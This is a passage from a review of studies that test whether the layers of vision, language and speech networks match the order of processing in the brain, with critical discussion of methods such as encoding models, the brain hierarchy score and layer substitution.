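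The standard errors of these averages were at most 0.1, but they measure variation among the voxels of one brain and give little information about other people. The four areas also span only about three of the eight layers. Most of the voxels assigned to the last three layers were further forward than LOC, and outside the four named areas the models predicted only 8% of voxels better than chance. Predictions got worse with depth, with the median correlation falling from 0.50 for voxels assigned to layer 2 to 0.16 for those assigned to layer 8. Güçlü and van Gerven attribute this decline to noisier voxels and to differences in how active the layers were.

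They also fitted a separate model for every combination of feature map and voxel. No feature map predicted only one voxel, and no voxel depended on only one feature map. Some maps were fairly specific, though. One map from layer 1 had above-average accuracy only for voxels in early visual areas, and one from layer 5 only for voxels in later areas.

In the undated manuscript *Convolutional Neural Networks Mimic the Hierarchy of Visual Representations*, Stansbury, Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gradient in four people who viewed color photographs. They compared AlexNet with a baseline that assigned each voxel to one of two simpler models, one using edge-like filters and the other using labels for 19 object categories. The baseline did almost as well as the network in the earliest areas and in later areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The network's advantage was largest in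 intermediate areas, where it explained 4.7% of the variance in V4, against 3.5% for the baseline, and 10.8% in the lateral occipital area, against 8.4%.

A network that begins with edges and ends with categories will match the two ends of the visual cortex almost regardless of what happens in between. The intermediate areas are therefore a better test of whether the stages correspond, and the network's gain there was modest. Stansbury and colleagues caution that similar features don't show that the brain and the network perform the same computations.

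Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, matched the depth of a network's layers to both the location and the timing of brain responses. Fifteen people viewed the same 118 photographs in fMRI and in MEG. Cichy and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to compare each layer of an eight-layer object-recognition network with every small patch of cortex and every millisecond of the MEG signal. In fMRI, shallow layers matched only the occipital lobe at the back of the head, and deep layers matched regions further forward. The same pattern appeared when they tested only the similarity unique to each layer.

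The order in time was weaker. Across all eight layers, the rank correlation between a layer's depth and the delay at which its match to the MEG data peaked was 0.35. Over the first four layers the relationship was weak and negative, so the positive figure comes from the last four. The data therefore support a distinction between earlier and later processing better than a sequence of eight steps. The order also depended on training, since the same network with random weights produced the reverse order.

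The fMRI order also appeared along the dorsal stream, into the parietal cortex. Cichy and colleagues take this as evidence that the dorsal stream represents objects even when people are not attending to them or planning to act on them. Alternatively, layer depth may track some property that changes along both streams, such as how much of the image each neuron responds to.

### Repeating the result

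Several later studies found the gradient again. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* describes a hierarchical correspondence between AlexNet and ten areas of the human ventral stream. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* used a version of AlexNet trained on a different set of photographs and found a shift from early layers in early visual cortex to late layers in high visual cortex. The image transformer DINOv3 also shows the gradient when compared with fMRI data, so the pattern is not limited to older convolutional networks.

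Recordings from monkeys give the clearest test of whether earlier layers better predict earlier visual areas and later layers better predict later ones. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the first half of an object-recognition network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half did, while the second half predicted IT better. Both differences were statistically significant. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared V4 with V1 using networks trained on many tasks. For most networks, the layer that best predicted V4 was deeper than the one that best predicted V1. But the same layer predicted both areas best when the network was untrained or was trained to detect edges, solve image jigsaws or find vanishing points. For several other simple tasks, the higher layers kept most of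 the lower layers' predictive power, so the order was less strict.

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that networks with different architectures explained human IT equally well once researchers had trained them and reweighted their features to fit the brain data. The networks also explained V1 equally well, with the fitted weights favoring earlier layers. All of them pass an image through a series of filters that each cover a small region, and that shared design seemed to matter more than their differences. The results may therefore be better evidence about the shared design than about any one network.

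Defenders of the hierarchy interpret the gradient as a measure of computational distance. On this view, set out in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, recognizing an object requires a long series of simple transformations. Visual areas represent different things because they sit at different points in that series, and a network's layers indicate how far along each area is. If so, networks that recognize objects better should show a clearer match between layers and areas, or at least still show one.

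### The brain hierarchy score

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, tested this on 29 networks, all trained to recognize the same thousand categories. They used fMRI data from three people who had viewed 1,200 training images five times each and 50 test images 24 times each. The analysis covered five regions: V1, V2, V3, V4 and a combined higher visual region that included areas responsive to objects, faces and places.

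The score is the average of a decoding score and an encoding score. For decoding, Nonaka and colleagues took up to 1,000 units from each layer and predicted each unit's activity from the voxels of each region. The region that predicted a unit best was its "top" region. The decoding score is the rank correlation, across units, between the number of a unit's layer and the number of its top region. The encoding score reverses the direction by finding the best layer for each voxel. Because the networks have different numbers of layers, they used the first layer, the last layer and three layers picked at random, and averaged over 10,000 random picks.

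A small invented example shows how the decoding half works. Suppose a network has four layers with one unit each. If the units' top regions, in layer order, are V1, V2, V4 and V4, the rank correlation is 0.95. If they are V1, V3, V1 and higher visual cortex, the correlation is only 0.63 because the third layer returns to V1, even though the network still begins at V1 and ends at the higher region. A layer whose units are spread over many regions also lowers the score.

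AlexNet, which names 57% of test images correctly, scored 0.42, higher than some much more accurate networks. ResNet-152, which has connections that skip layers, is 78% accurate and scored 0.14, and NASNet-Large is 83% accurate and scored 0.17. Across all 29 networks, the correlation between recognition accuracy and the score was −0.73. When Nonaka and colleagues predicted one person's voxels from another person's, they obtained a score of 0.59, which they treat as an upper bound.

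More accurate networks nevertheless predicted individual areas better. The correlation between recognition accuracy and the best layer's prediction was 0.76 for V4 and 0.68 for higher visual cortex. A network can therefore become better at predicting each area while the order of its layers becomes less like the order of the areas, which weakens the case for treating a high brain score as evidence of a shared hierarchy.

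Nonaka and colleagues then looked for network features that might explain the differences. The networks with the highest scores tended to be simple chains of layers, often ending in fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the entire layer below. In networks with connections that skip layers, the best-matching area alternated between V1 and V3 across layers, perhaps because these connections carry early representations forward. In networks whose layers split into parallel branches, each layer contained units that matched different areas.

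Experiments supported part of this account. Nonaka and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet with zero to five fully connected layers, and the version with two scored highest. Widening the filters in the next-to-last layer of another small network, so that each unit drew on more of the image, also raised its score. But adding two fully connected layers to a network built like a ResNet raised its score only from 0.38 to 0.41. Among the 29 networks, deeper ones scored lower, yet adding layers to a plain network raised its score.

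Nonaka and colleagues conclude that plain feedforward connections probably dominate in forming the brain's hierarchy, because networks with such connections match it best. This inference is less certain than the measurements, because the score was designed for a single chain, while the visual cortex also has connections that skip areas and run in parallel. They say the score cannot represent branches or loops, so a brain-like network with those features might score badly.

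The score also depends heavily on how researchers order the cortex. When Nonaka and colleagues divided the visual cortex by a gradient in resting-state activity instead of by the standard areas, the average score across the 29 networks fell to 0.04 with five divisions and 0.02 with ten. This whole-brain gradient runs broadly from sensory to association cortex and may be too coarse to divide the visual cortex. The standard order from V1 to higher visual cortex also has much better anatomical support. Still, the result shows that layer depth does not follow every ordering of the cortex from sensory to abstract.

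Defenders of the hierarchy can reasonably answer that networks score lower because of engineering details. A skip connection leaves early information available in a late layer, so some units there will match V1 even if others represent much more complex features. But defenders who give this answer must accept that a layer of a modern network is not a single stage of processing.

### Replacing a layer with brain activity

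An encoding model measures how well the activity of a layer and a brain area vary together, but they can vary together without playing the same role. Sexton and Love (2022) proposed a stricter test in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. If a layer corresponds to V4, the rest of the network should still recognize the object when V4's activity replaces the layer's.

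Their network was VGG-16, a plain convolutional network. To test a given layer, they split the network in two, so that its output is

f(image) = g′(g(image)),

where g is everything up to and including the chosen layer and g′ is everything after it. Brain activity and network activity come in different units and dimensions, so they first used a set of training images to fit a linear map W from an area's responses, r, to the layer's activations. This regression runs from brain to model, the reverse of an encoding model. For each held-out image, they then computed

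g′(Wr).

The later layers received a translation of the brain's response to the image and nothing from the image itself.

They applied the test to two sets of human fMRI recordings and to recordings of neurons in V4 and IT from two macaques. For the human data, they measured how often the network gave a category a higher probability for an image in that category than for one outside it. The objects shown to the monkeys did not fit the network's categories, so they measured how far the network's output from brain activity differed from its output for the image itself.

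Every area, from V1 through the rest of the human ventral stream and in both V4 and IT in the monkeys, did best when its activity replaced a late layer. When Sexton and Love ran a standard encoding analysis on the same monkey recordings, V4 matched earlier layers and IT later ones, as usual. The disagreement therefore comes from the method, not from unusual data.

The two methods measure different parts of the brain's activity. An encoding analysis mainly reflects whatever accounts for most of the variation, which in early areas is simple features such as edges. The substitution test measures only the part that helps the network name the object, however small. Sexton and Love conclude that even early areas contain information about object categories, mixed in with a much larger response to simple features.

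They suggest that this information comes from IT through long-range feedback. To test this, they divided the monkey recordings into 10-millisecond steps and used Granger causality, which checks whether one signal's past improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past provides. In overall firing, V4 first predicted IT. In a measure of how well each area's activity could drive the network, IT first predicted V4, and later each area predicted the other. Feedback would produce this pattern, but so could a third area whose signals reached IT slightly before they reached V4, because Granger causality shows only that one signal helps to forecast another.

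The most serious objection to the substitution test is that early layers may be harder to drive for reasons unrelated to the brain. An early layer holds a detailed map of the image, and a few hundred voxels may not contain enough detail to reconstruct it. Errors might also grow as they pass through the remaining layers. When Sexton and Love added random noise to a layer, however, the later layers reduced the error. When they replaced the brain data with a compressed version of the image's pixels, the earliest layers gave the best results, so the test does not automatically favor late layers.

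These checks rule out a built-in bias, but they don't settle whether the fMRI data are good enough. The compressed images had no measurement noise and contained 1,200 numbers each, which makes them a much better source of visual detail than an fMRI recording. Sexton and Love respond that if the V1 data are too poor to drive an early layer, nobody should use them to claim that V1 corresponds to that layer. This is a fair reply to the founding fMRI studies, but it also means that the failure at early layers cannot show that V1 neurons are unlike those layers.

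Success at a late layer also doesn't show that V1 represents images as that layer does, because the map W can pick out a small part of V1's activity and discard the rest. The finding does count against a strict hierarchy, in which V1 would contain only V1-like features. It is compatible with a looser one, in which all areas contain several kinds of information and the mixture changes along the ventral stream.

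Other evidence favors the looser picture. *Representational Content of Oscillatory Brain Activity during Object Recognition* warns that a single fMRI pattern may mix simple and complex activity from different moments, because fMRI adds up several seconds of activity. A region that responds first to edges and later to feedback about objects would appear to respond to both at once. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* found the familiar gradient when each image appeared alone, without any cue about what to expect, but its main result concerns high-level signals in early areas.

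Simple features also persist in late visual areas. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* decoded the orientation of lines from fMRI patterns in macaque areas from V1 to IT. The IT voxels that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects, and the top layers of convolutional networks contained units with the same property. In this respect, the networks resemble the cortex, but neither fits the textbook sequence from simple to complex features.

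### Training networks on brain activity

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from networks that learned to recognize objects in a fixed chain of layers. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, asked whether a model needs a hierarchy to predict the visual cortex accurately. They trained networks directly on fMRI data from eight people who had each viewed between 9,000 and 10,000 natural scenes, most of them three times. This was enough data to fit an entire network rather than only the final regression.

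St-Yves and colleagues separate three meanings of hierarchy that other studies often run together:

- In a compositional hierarchy, the representations in later areas take more nonlinear steps to compute.
- In an entailment hierarchy, later representations are built from earlier ones, so an accurate model of V4 has to contain most of what is needed to model V1.
- In an integration hierarchy, later areas combine information from larger regions of the image.

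A system can have one of these hierarchies without the others. For example, if two units each applied a single nonlinear step to the image, but one covered a much larger region, they would form an integration hierarchy but neither of the other two.

St-Yves and colleagues built two kinds of brain-trained model. The single-branch model was one chain of layers that predicted V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. The multi-branch model had four fully separate networks, one for each area. In both models, the prediction for each voxel could draw on every layer, so either model could have learned a hierarchy if that had improved its predictions. For comparison, they fitted encoding models to a version of AlexNet trained on object recognition.

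The single-branch model predicted about 80% of voxels better than AlexNet did, and it kept this advantage on artificial images it had not been trained on, such as gratings and noise. The multi-branch model was roughly as accurate as the single-branch one in V1, V2 and V3, and more accurate in 68% of V4 voxels. But it also had many more adjustable parameters, and when St-Yves and colleagues gave the two designs equal capacity, neither had a clear advantage.

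The single-branch and multi-branch models had learned different kinds of representation. St-Yves and colleagues tested for a compositional hierarchy by measuring how much of each prediction depended on the bottom half of the layers. In AlexNet and the single-branch model, the unique contribution of the bottom half fell from about 60% in V1 to about 30% in V4, which is the familiar gradient. In the multi-branch model, it was about 75% in V1, V2 and V3 and above 90% in V4. That model needed no more processing steps to predict V4 than to predict V1.

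To test for an entailment hierarchy, St-Yves and colleagues copied a model's predictions for each brain area into a separate network. They then froze the network for one area, such as V4, and trained only a new output stage to predict another, such as V1. If V4's representation is built from V1's, the V4 network should predict V1 well, but the V1 network should predict V4 badly. They summarized the results as an index, in which 1 means strict entailment and 0 means none. AlexNet scored 1.0, the single-branch model 0.9 and the multi-branch model 0.3. The same test on the brain recordings gave 0.0, although they warn that noise in the recordings makes this figure hard to interpret.

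Only the integration hierarchy appeared in both brain-trained models. In each, the region of the image that influenced a voxel grew from V1 to V4. St-Yves and colleagues think this explains why a single chain of filters also produces the other two hierarchies. In such a chain, only deep layers can draw on large parts of the image, so a model that has to predict voxels with large receptive fields will use its deep layers for them. The ordered correspondence would then follow from the growth of receptive fields and the network's design, and would tell us little about how many steps the brain takes. Widening the filters in Nonaka and colleagues' networks raised the brain hierarchy score, which fits this explanation.

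One reply from defenders of the hierarchy is that a model can predict an area's activity accurately and still be wrong about how the brain produces it. St-Yves and colleagues agree. Removing the V1 network from their multi-branch model would leave the other three networks untouched, whereas inactivating V1 in an animal greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4, so the brain clearly does pass signals through V1. Their experiment shows that good predictions do not require a hierarchical model, but it does not show that the brain's anatomy lacks a hierarchy.

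This reply defends the hierarchical view, but if a model with no shared stages predicts V1 to V4 as well as one with shared stages, prediction accuracy alone cannot favor the hierarchical model. Evidence that the areas depend on one another has to come from anatomy and from experiments that silence parts of the brain.

A better reply is that the experiment stopped at V4, and the differences among V1, V2, V3 and V4 may be small enough for a shallow model to handle. In Güçlü and van Gerven's data, the average preferred layer moved by only 1.2 layers from V1 to V4 and then by 1.9 from V4 to LOC. The recordings by Yamins and colleagues likewise show the sharpest contrast between V4 and IT, whose neurons tolerate large changes in an object's position and pose. A multi-branch model that predicted IT just as well from its shallow layers would be much stronger evidence against the hierarchy.

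The models' accuracy also limits the conclusion. Averaged over an area, they explained between 37% and 78% of the explainable variance. The hierarchical and non-hierarchical brain-trained models also made very similar predictions, closer to each other's than to AlexNet's. Differences in hierarchy may therefore affect the output only slightly, and the unexplained variance could contain the evidence needed to distinguish the two designs. So far, St-Yves and colleagues have shown only that the fMRI data are compatible with either.

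They also raise the possibility that V1, V2, V3 and V4 represent different things because they serve different purposes, rather than being steps toward object recognition. V2, for example, could directly support behavior that has little to do with naming objects, whereas on the standard account it exists mainly to provide input to V4. Networks trained on one task are poorly suited to deciding between these accounts, because their intermediate layers serve only the final layer.

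The mouse visual cortex looks more parallel than the primate one, with no clear order among the five areas beyond V1 that Shi and colleagues tested. This supports the case for a hierarchy in primates, because a method that imposed an order on any set of visual areas should have produced one among those five as well. It also suggests that a long chain of layers may be the wrong model for some brains, however well its individual layers predict their activity.

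A model's training task may matter as much as the arrangement of its layers. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network with feedback that learned, without object labels, to predict the immediate future of its visual input from the recent past. Of the models compared, it aligned most closely with representations in the mouse visual cortex. It also reproduced properties of neurons in macaque V1 and V2 and developed the sensitivity to overall motion found along the route to the motion area MT. Some of these effects depended on feedback. The network's layers form a hierarchy, but later layers influence earlier ones, so a layer's depth no longer gives the number of steps a signal has passed through.

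## Do language and speech models share the brain's order of processing?

Language researchers look for two kinds of order. Some test whether deeper layers match later brain areas, as the vision researchers did. Others test whether deeper layers match a single area's activity at later moments after each word. The second kind has better support in language, but it is an order in time, whereas the gradient in the visual cortex runs across areas. Speech researchers can compare networks with a better-known route, from the ear to the auditory cortex and beyond, but they also disagree about whether layers follow it.

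### An order in time within language areas

The most detailed evidence comes from Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the cortex listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Goldstein and colleagues measured activity between 70 and 200 cycles per second, which closely follows the firing of nearby neurons. Seven of the patients had electrodes in the four areas of interest:

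- the middle superior temporal gyrus, close to early auditory cortex (28 electrodes);
- the anterior superior temporal gyrus, further forward (13);
- the temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe (6);
- the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area (46).

These electrodes were selected because GloVe, a simpler set of word vectors that gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, predicted their activity better than chance. The selection therefore did not depend on the language models under test.

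Goldstein and colleagues then gave a transcript of the podcast to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers. They represented each word by the vectors the model computed at the previous word, from up to 1,023 words of context, so the vectors did not depend on the word itself. The researchers compressed each layer's 1,600 numbers to 50 and fitted a separate linear regression for every combination of layer, electrode and lag. The lags ran from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds, and at each lag the regression predicted the average activity in a 200-millisecond window. This gave 48 × 161 = 7,728 scores per electrode, each a correlation between predicted and recorded activity on held-out words.

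The main analysis covered the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as most likely to come next. In the inferior frontal gyrus, all 48 layers predicted activity around the start of the word, but their predictions were best at different times. Layer 5 tended to peak before layer 25, and layer 25 before layer 45. The correlation between a layer's depth and the lag of its peak was 0.85 there, 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. The middle superior temporal gyrus showed no clear order, with a rank correlation of −0.24. Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers, gave similar results.

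The peaks were also more spread out in areas further from auditory cortex. In the temporal pole, the first layer predicted activity best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. Goldstein and colleagues used this spread to estimate how long each area takes to integrate information. The estimate was longer in the anterior superior temporal gyrus than in the middle, and longer still in the temporal pole, in line with earlier evidence that areas far from sensory cortex integrate information over longer periods.

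### Interpreting the order in time

Here, a single area matches the layers one after another, whereas in the visual cortex successive layers match successive areas. The inferior frontal gyrus is a late language area on most accounts, yet even the shallow layers of GPT-2 XL predict its activity. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that an area may work like a recurrent network, which applies the same connections repeatedly over time, rather than like one layer in a stack. If so, their result is evidence against assigning each layer its own place in the cortex.

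A high correlation between depth and lag can arise without 48 ordered steps. If layers 1 to 24 all peaked at one lag and layers 25 to 48 all peaked at a later one, the correlation between layer number and lag would be 0.87, slightly higher than the figure for the inferior frontal gyrus. The real peaks shift more gradually, although Goldstein and colleagues note that some groups of layers peaked together. In the temporal pole, the peaks span about 500 milliseconds, or roughly 10 milliseconds per layer, while each score averages over 200 milliseconds of activity. The recordings can therefore separate early, middle and late layers, but not adjacent ones.

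The significance tests have a related weakness. Goldstein and colleagues calculated p-values as small as 10⁻²¹ by treating the 48 layers as separate observations, but neighboring transformer layers are nearly identical and tend to peak at similar times. In the example with one jump, the p-value would also be tiny, even though the layers have only two distinct peaks, which would fall in the expected order half the time by chance. Goldstein and colleagues also shuffled the layer numbers, but this does not fix the problem, because it compares the real layers with sequences in which neighbors are unrelated.

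Their better evidence is a mixed-effects model that let the relationship between depth and lag vary across electrodes and patients. The average relationship was still significant (p < 0.001), so the order is unlikely to come from a few unusual electrodes. However, the model estimated one slope for all four areas together, so it cannot establish the order separately in an area such as the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes.

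The order could also arise simply because the vectors come from the previous word's position. The early layers mostly describe that word, while the late layers are closer to a prediction of the next one. A listener hears the two words in that order, so early layers would match earlier brain activity even if the brain did nothing like the model's intermediate steps. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the 46 layers between the first and last with "pseudo-layers", weighted averages of the first and last layers' vectors, and repeating this 10,000 times. The real layers gave higher correlations between depth and lag than the pseudo-layers did (p < 0.01).

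This control rules out a linear blend of the two words, but not a nonlinear shift in which the model drops information about the previous word and builds up information about the next one at uneven rates. The words that GPT-2 XL failed to predict provide a further test, because for these words the late layers point toward the wrong continuation. Among 1,808 words outside the model's top five guesses, the correlation fell to 0.57 in the temporal pole and 0.09 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, but remained 0.81 in the inferior frontal gyrus. The simple explanation could therefore account for much of the order in the temporal lobe. It fits the inferior frontal gyrus less well, although a wrong guess can still resemble the right word in meaning or grammar.

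Goldstein and colleagues also built a traditional linguistic sequence, with separate vectors for a word's sounds, meaningful parts, grammatical role and meaning. These vectors predicted brain activity less well than the language models did, and the timing of their peaks showed no significant order. But a sequence of only four levels would be unlikely to show a significant order. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that linguistic stages fail to match the brain's timing than that language models predict brain activity more accurately.

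How well a layer predicts brain activity is a separate question from when its fit peaks. In the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22, near the middle, fitted best, and scores fell off toward both ends. To check whether the other layers fitted only because they resembled layer 22, Goldstein and colleagues removed the part of each word's vector that pointed in the same direction as its layer-22 vector. The layers' fits still peaked in order. But this removes only one direction per word, so the layers may still share information in other forms. The middle layers predicted the middle superior temporal gyrus especially well, but the layers' fits there did not peak in order.

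### Layers and areas in language

If language models shared the cortex's spatial hierarchy, shallow layers would best fit areas near auditory cortex and deep layers would best fit association areas. Yang and colleagues summarize several fMRI studies that support this. Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that middle layers of BERT best predicted primary auditory cortex, while deeper layers best predicted the left middle temporal gyrus, the angular gyrus and parts of the frontal cortex. Mischler and colleagues (2024) related how well each layer matched a region to that region's distance from sensory cortex. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* used surface electrodes and a 30-minute story, and also found that the best layer varied across regions along a language hierarchy.

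Other results make it harder to treat a layer's depth as a stage of processing. Several groups, including Caucheteux and King (2022), found that middle layers fit the brain best overall. According to *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, the best layer also comes relatively earlier in larger models. The halfway layers of a small model and a large one therefore need not correspond to the same point in the brain's processing.

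Yang and colleagues tested the spatial hierarchy by recording fMRI from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers as they listened to *The Little Prince*. They averaged the signal within 400 cortical and 16 subcortical regions and predicted each region's signal from every layer of multilingual BERT.

They found little sign of such a hierarchy. The few differences between layers were mainly in Mandarin, where middle layers (about 5 and 6) differed from late ones (about 10 to 12) in a small subset of regions. The maps of preferred layers also differed across languages. The regions whose preferred layers were early included the posterior superior temporal gyrus in Mandarin, frontal regions in English, and occipital regions, at the back of the brain, in French. None of the three maps ran from early layers in sensory cortex to late layers in association cortex.

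These scores stayed nearly flat even though the model's representations changed with depth. Yang and colleagues compared the layers using centered kernel alignment and found that, in all three languages, similarity fell steadily as the layers got further apart. They suggest that the scores mostly depend on information about word meanings that the model keeps from layer to layer. The residual stream would make it easy to keep this information.

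In English, scores at every layer were highest in the default mode network, a set of association regions active during story comprehension. Moving up the layers did not shift the advantage from one network to another. Scores were also high in primary auditory cortex, although the model received only text, so part of the fit may come from something as simple as the timing of the words.

BERT processes a sentence in both directions, so its vector for a word can reflect words that the listener has not yet heard. To check whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated the English comparison with two models that use only the preceding words. In GPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL with 12 layers, 92.4% of layer pairs did not differ significantly in any of the 416 regions, and each remaining pair differed in only one. In Mistral, a newer model with 32 layers, about a quarter of layer pairs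 differed in at least one region, and the largest difference, between layers 1 and 14, covered 58 regions. The best-predicted regions did not move steadily from sensory to association cortex with depth in either model.

Yang and colleagues also questioned whether the models' main advantage, their use of context, matters much to these scores. FastText, which like GloVe assigns each word a fixed vector, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT in all three languages. In English, the average correlation was 0.0197 for FastText, 0.0157 for BERT's context-free input layer, and 0.0141 for its last layer.

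The two BERT figures do not fit well with Yang and colleagues' discussion, where they describe the last layer as better than the input layer. In their region-by-region test, the two layers did not differ significantly, and in a pooled analysis the input layer did slightly better. When they fitted both layers together, though, the last layer explained unique variance in 46 regions and the input layer in none. Context therefore added some information, but those 46 regions were not concentrated in the areas that researchers usually associate with understanding context.

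Several features of the design limit how much these results count against a hierarchy:

- **Averaging within regions.** If neighboring voxels prefer different layers, a regional average can hide the difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this.
- **Short context.** BERT received one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. Most of the information that a listener accumulates over an hour and a half of story was unavailable to every layer.
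- **Small scores.** When the average correlation is about 0.015, even a real difference between layers may be too small to detect. A non-significant difference is not evidence that two layers are equally good.
- **One simple story.** *The Little Prince* has plain grammar and a mostly linear plot. Fixed word vectors may do relatively well on such a text and worse on one that requires more disambiguation.

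The disagreement between the three preferred-layer maps is harder to dismiss. Each map was repeatable within its own language, so noise between listeners is not an obvious explanation. Differences between the translations, the narrators and BERT's training data in each language could contribute, but a hierarchy general to language processing should appear despite them.

### Speech networks and the auditory cortex

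Networks that process sound can be compared more directly with the auditory pathway, because they start from the same kind of input as the ear. Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, trained a convolutional network to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of two seconds of speech mixed with background noise, and to classify two seconds of music into one of 41 genres. Its input was a "cochleagram", a picture of the sound's frequencies over time that imitates processing in the inner ear.

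Kell and colleagues compared nearly 200 network designs and chose the one that performed best. It had seven shared layers, then split into one branch for speech and one for music. It matched human listeners on both tasks, and the same kinds of background noise made the tasks harder for both. The researchers then used each layer to predict fMRI responses to 165 everyday sounds, 113 of which were neither speech nor music, fitting the regressions on half the sounds and testing them on the other half. Across auditory cortex, the network explained a median of 69.9% of the explainable variance, against 55.1% for a standard model based on simple sound filters.

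Intermediate layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. This order might have arisen just because those surrounding areas respond selectively to speech and music, which the network had learned to classify. But the order remained when Kell and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 113 sounds that were neither speech nor music. A network with random weights did not show it, so it did not come simply from deeper filters covering longer stretches of sound. By contrast, *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech* (2021) reports that the architecture of an untrained speech network was enough to account significantly for the hierarchy of brain responses.

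Kell and colleagues also tested the match by comparing average responses, so the result cannot come from a flexible regression. Deeper layers of the trained network recognized speech in noise better than earlier ones, so the researchers asked whether the deeper layers suppressed noise-like sounds. They compared responses to natural sounds with stable statistics, which resemble noise, and to sounds whose statistics change. The deeper layers responded more strongly to the changing sounds. So did the areas outside primary auditory cortex, while primary auditory cortex responded about equally to both kinds.

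The hierarchy that Kell and colleagues found is coarse. They left the first and last layers out of the comparison between areas because those layers predicted auditory cortex poorly. Their main map shows only the difference between the third and fifth convolutional layers, although other pairs gave similar maps. Intermediate and deep layers predicted voxels selective for pitch or music about equally well. The data support a distinction between primary and surrounding areas, but not a separate area for each layer.

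Thompson, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Training neural networks to recognize speech increased their correspondence*, looked for a finer order and did not find one. They trained convolutional networks to recognize triphones, which are speech sounds defined together with the sounds on either side. They then compared the networks' layers with high-resolution fMRI of the cortex and the auditory regions below it, recorded while people listened to speech. Training made the networks more similar to the brain, and networks that recognized speech better were also more similar to it. But every region, in the cortex or below it, best matched the same layer, the first fully connected one.

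This is a serious difficulty for a shared hierarchy. Areas below the cortex process sound before the cortex does, so they should have matched earlier layers if the best-matching layer tracked the order of processing. Thompson and colleagues point out that the best-matching layer sits between the general-purpose intermediate layers and the specialized final ones. They suggest that a detailed match between layers and brain areas may require different architectures or training tasks.

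Two differences between the studies could explain why their results differ. Kell and colleagues' network learned to recognize whole words and musical genres, whereas Thompson and colleagues' networks learned units shorter than most words, a task that depends less on representations spanning longer stretches of speech. Kell and colleagues also tested a broad range of sounds, which may bring out large contrasts between brain areas that speech alone does not. Thompson and colleagues' finding still shows that a network can become more like the auditory system overall without acquiring its order of processing.

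Surveys of more models fall between these two results. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2022), in *Many, but not all, deep neural network audio models*, evaluated a wide range of networks and, as their title indicates, found the correspondence between layers and regions in many but not all of them. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (2023) reports parallels between networks trained on speech and the human auditory pathway. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks* calls the match between a speech recognizer's hidden layers and MEG responses only "quasi-hierarchical".

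A recent study with electrodes reports a clearer order. Fadelli (2026), in *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages*, describes how Keshishian, Mesgarani and colleagues recorded from 15 epilepsy patients listening to 30 minutes of stories and compared the recordings with a recurrent speech recognizer. This is one of the closer comparisons to how people listen, because the recognizer processes sound as it arrives, without access to later sound. Its deeper layers matched areas further from primary auditory cortex, and the information in its layers progressed from acoustic features to speech sounds, words and meanings. The order appeared only in networks trained on a specific language.

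Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, used recordings from nine patients listening to the same podcast that Goldstein and colleagues used. Instead of a text model, they used activations from Whisper, a speech-recognition model that takes audio as input. Layer 4 predicted the recordings best, and significantly better than every layer except layer 5. They averaged the scores within each patient before comparing patients, which avoids counting neighboring layers or moments as independent evidence.

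Early Whisper layers fitted brain activity best around the start of a word, and middle layers did so afterward. The best-fitting layer also changed from posterior auditory cortex toward the front of the temporal lobe and the frontal cortex. This order held for only part of the network, since the deepest layers did not fit best at the latest moments.

Two features of the method complicate the interpretation. First, Ciferri and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with an attention mechanism to convert Whisper's activations into brain activity, and it predicted the recordings much better than a linear regression did. But such a network can do some of the processing itself, so a good fit from an early layer does not show that the relevant information was readily available there. Second, each audio clip began 200 milliseconds before the word. When Ciferri and colleagues removed that portion,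 the peak in accuracy before the word disappeared. Part of the apparent timing therefore depends on how much sound the model receives, and not only on when the brain processes it.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a hierarchy. Goldstein and colleagues looked for an order in time within an area, while Yang and colleagues looked for an order across areas, and either could exist without the other. Yang and colleagues also used a much stricter test than a contrast between one shallow layer and one deep layer, which can reveal a hierarchy even if all the layers in between are interchangeable. They looked for a consistent progression through the whole network. Studies that report a coarse two-stage order and studies that find no detailed sequence may therefore both be right.

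Recording methods explain another part of the difference. The sequence of peaks that Goldstein and colleagues found in the temporal pole lasts about 500 milliseconds, while Yang and colleagues took about two seconds to collect each brain image. fMRI would therefore mix the stages together, and the layers would appear to fit equally well. This could reconcile the two studies' results in the inferior frontal gyrus.

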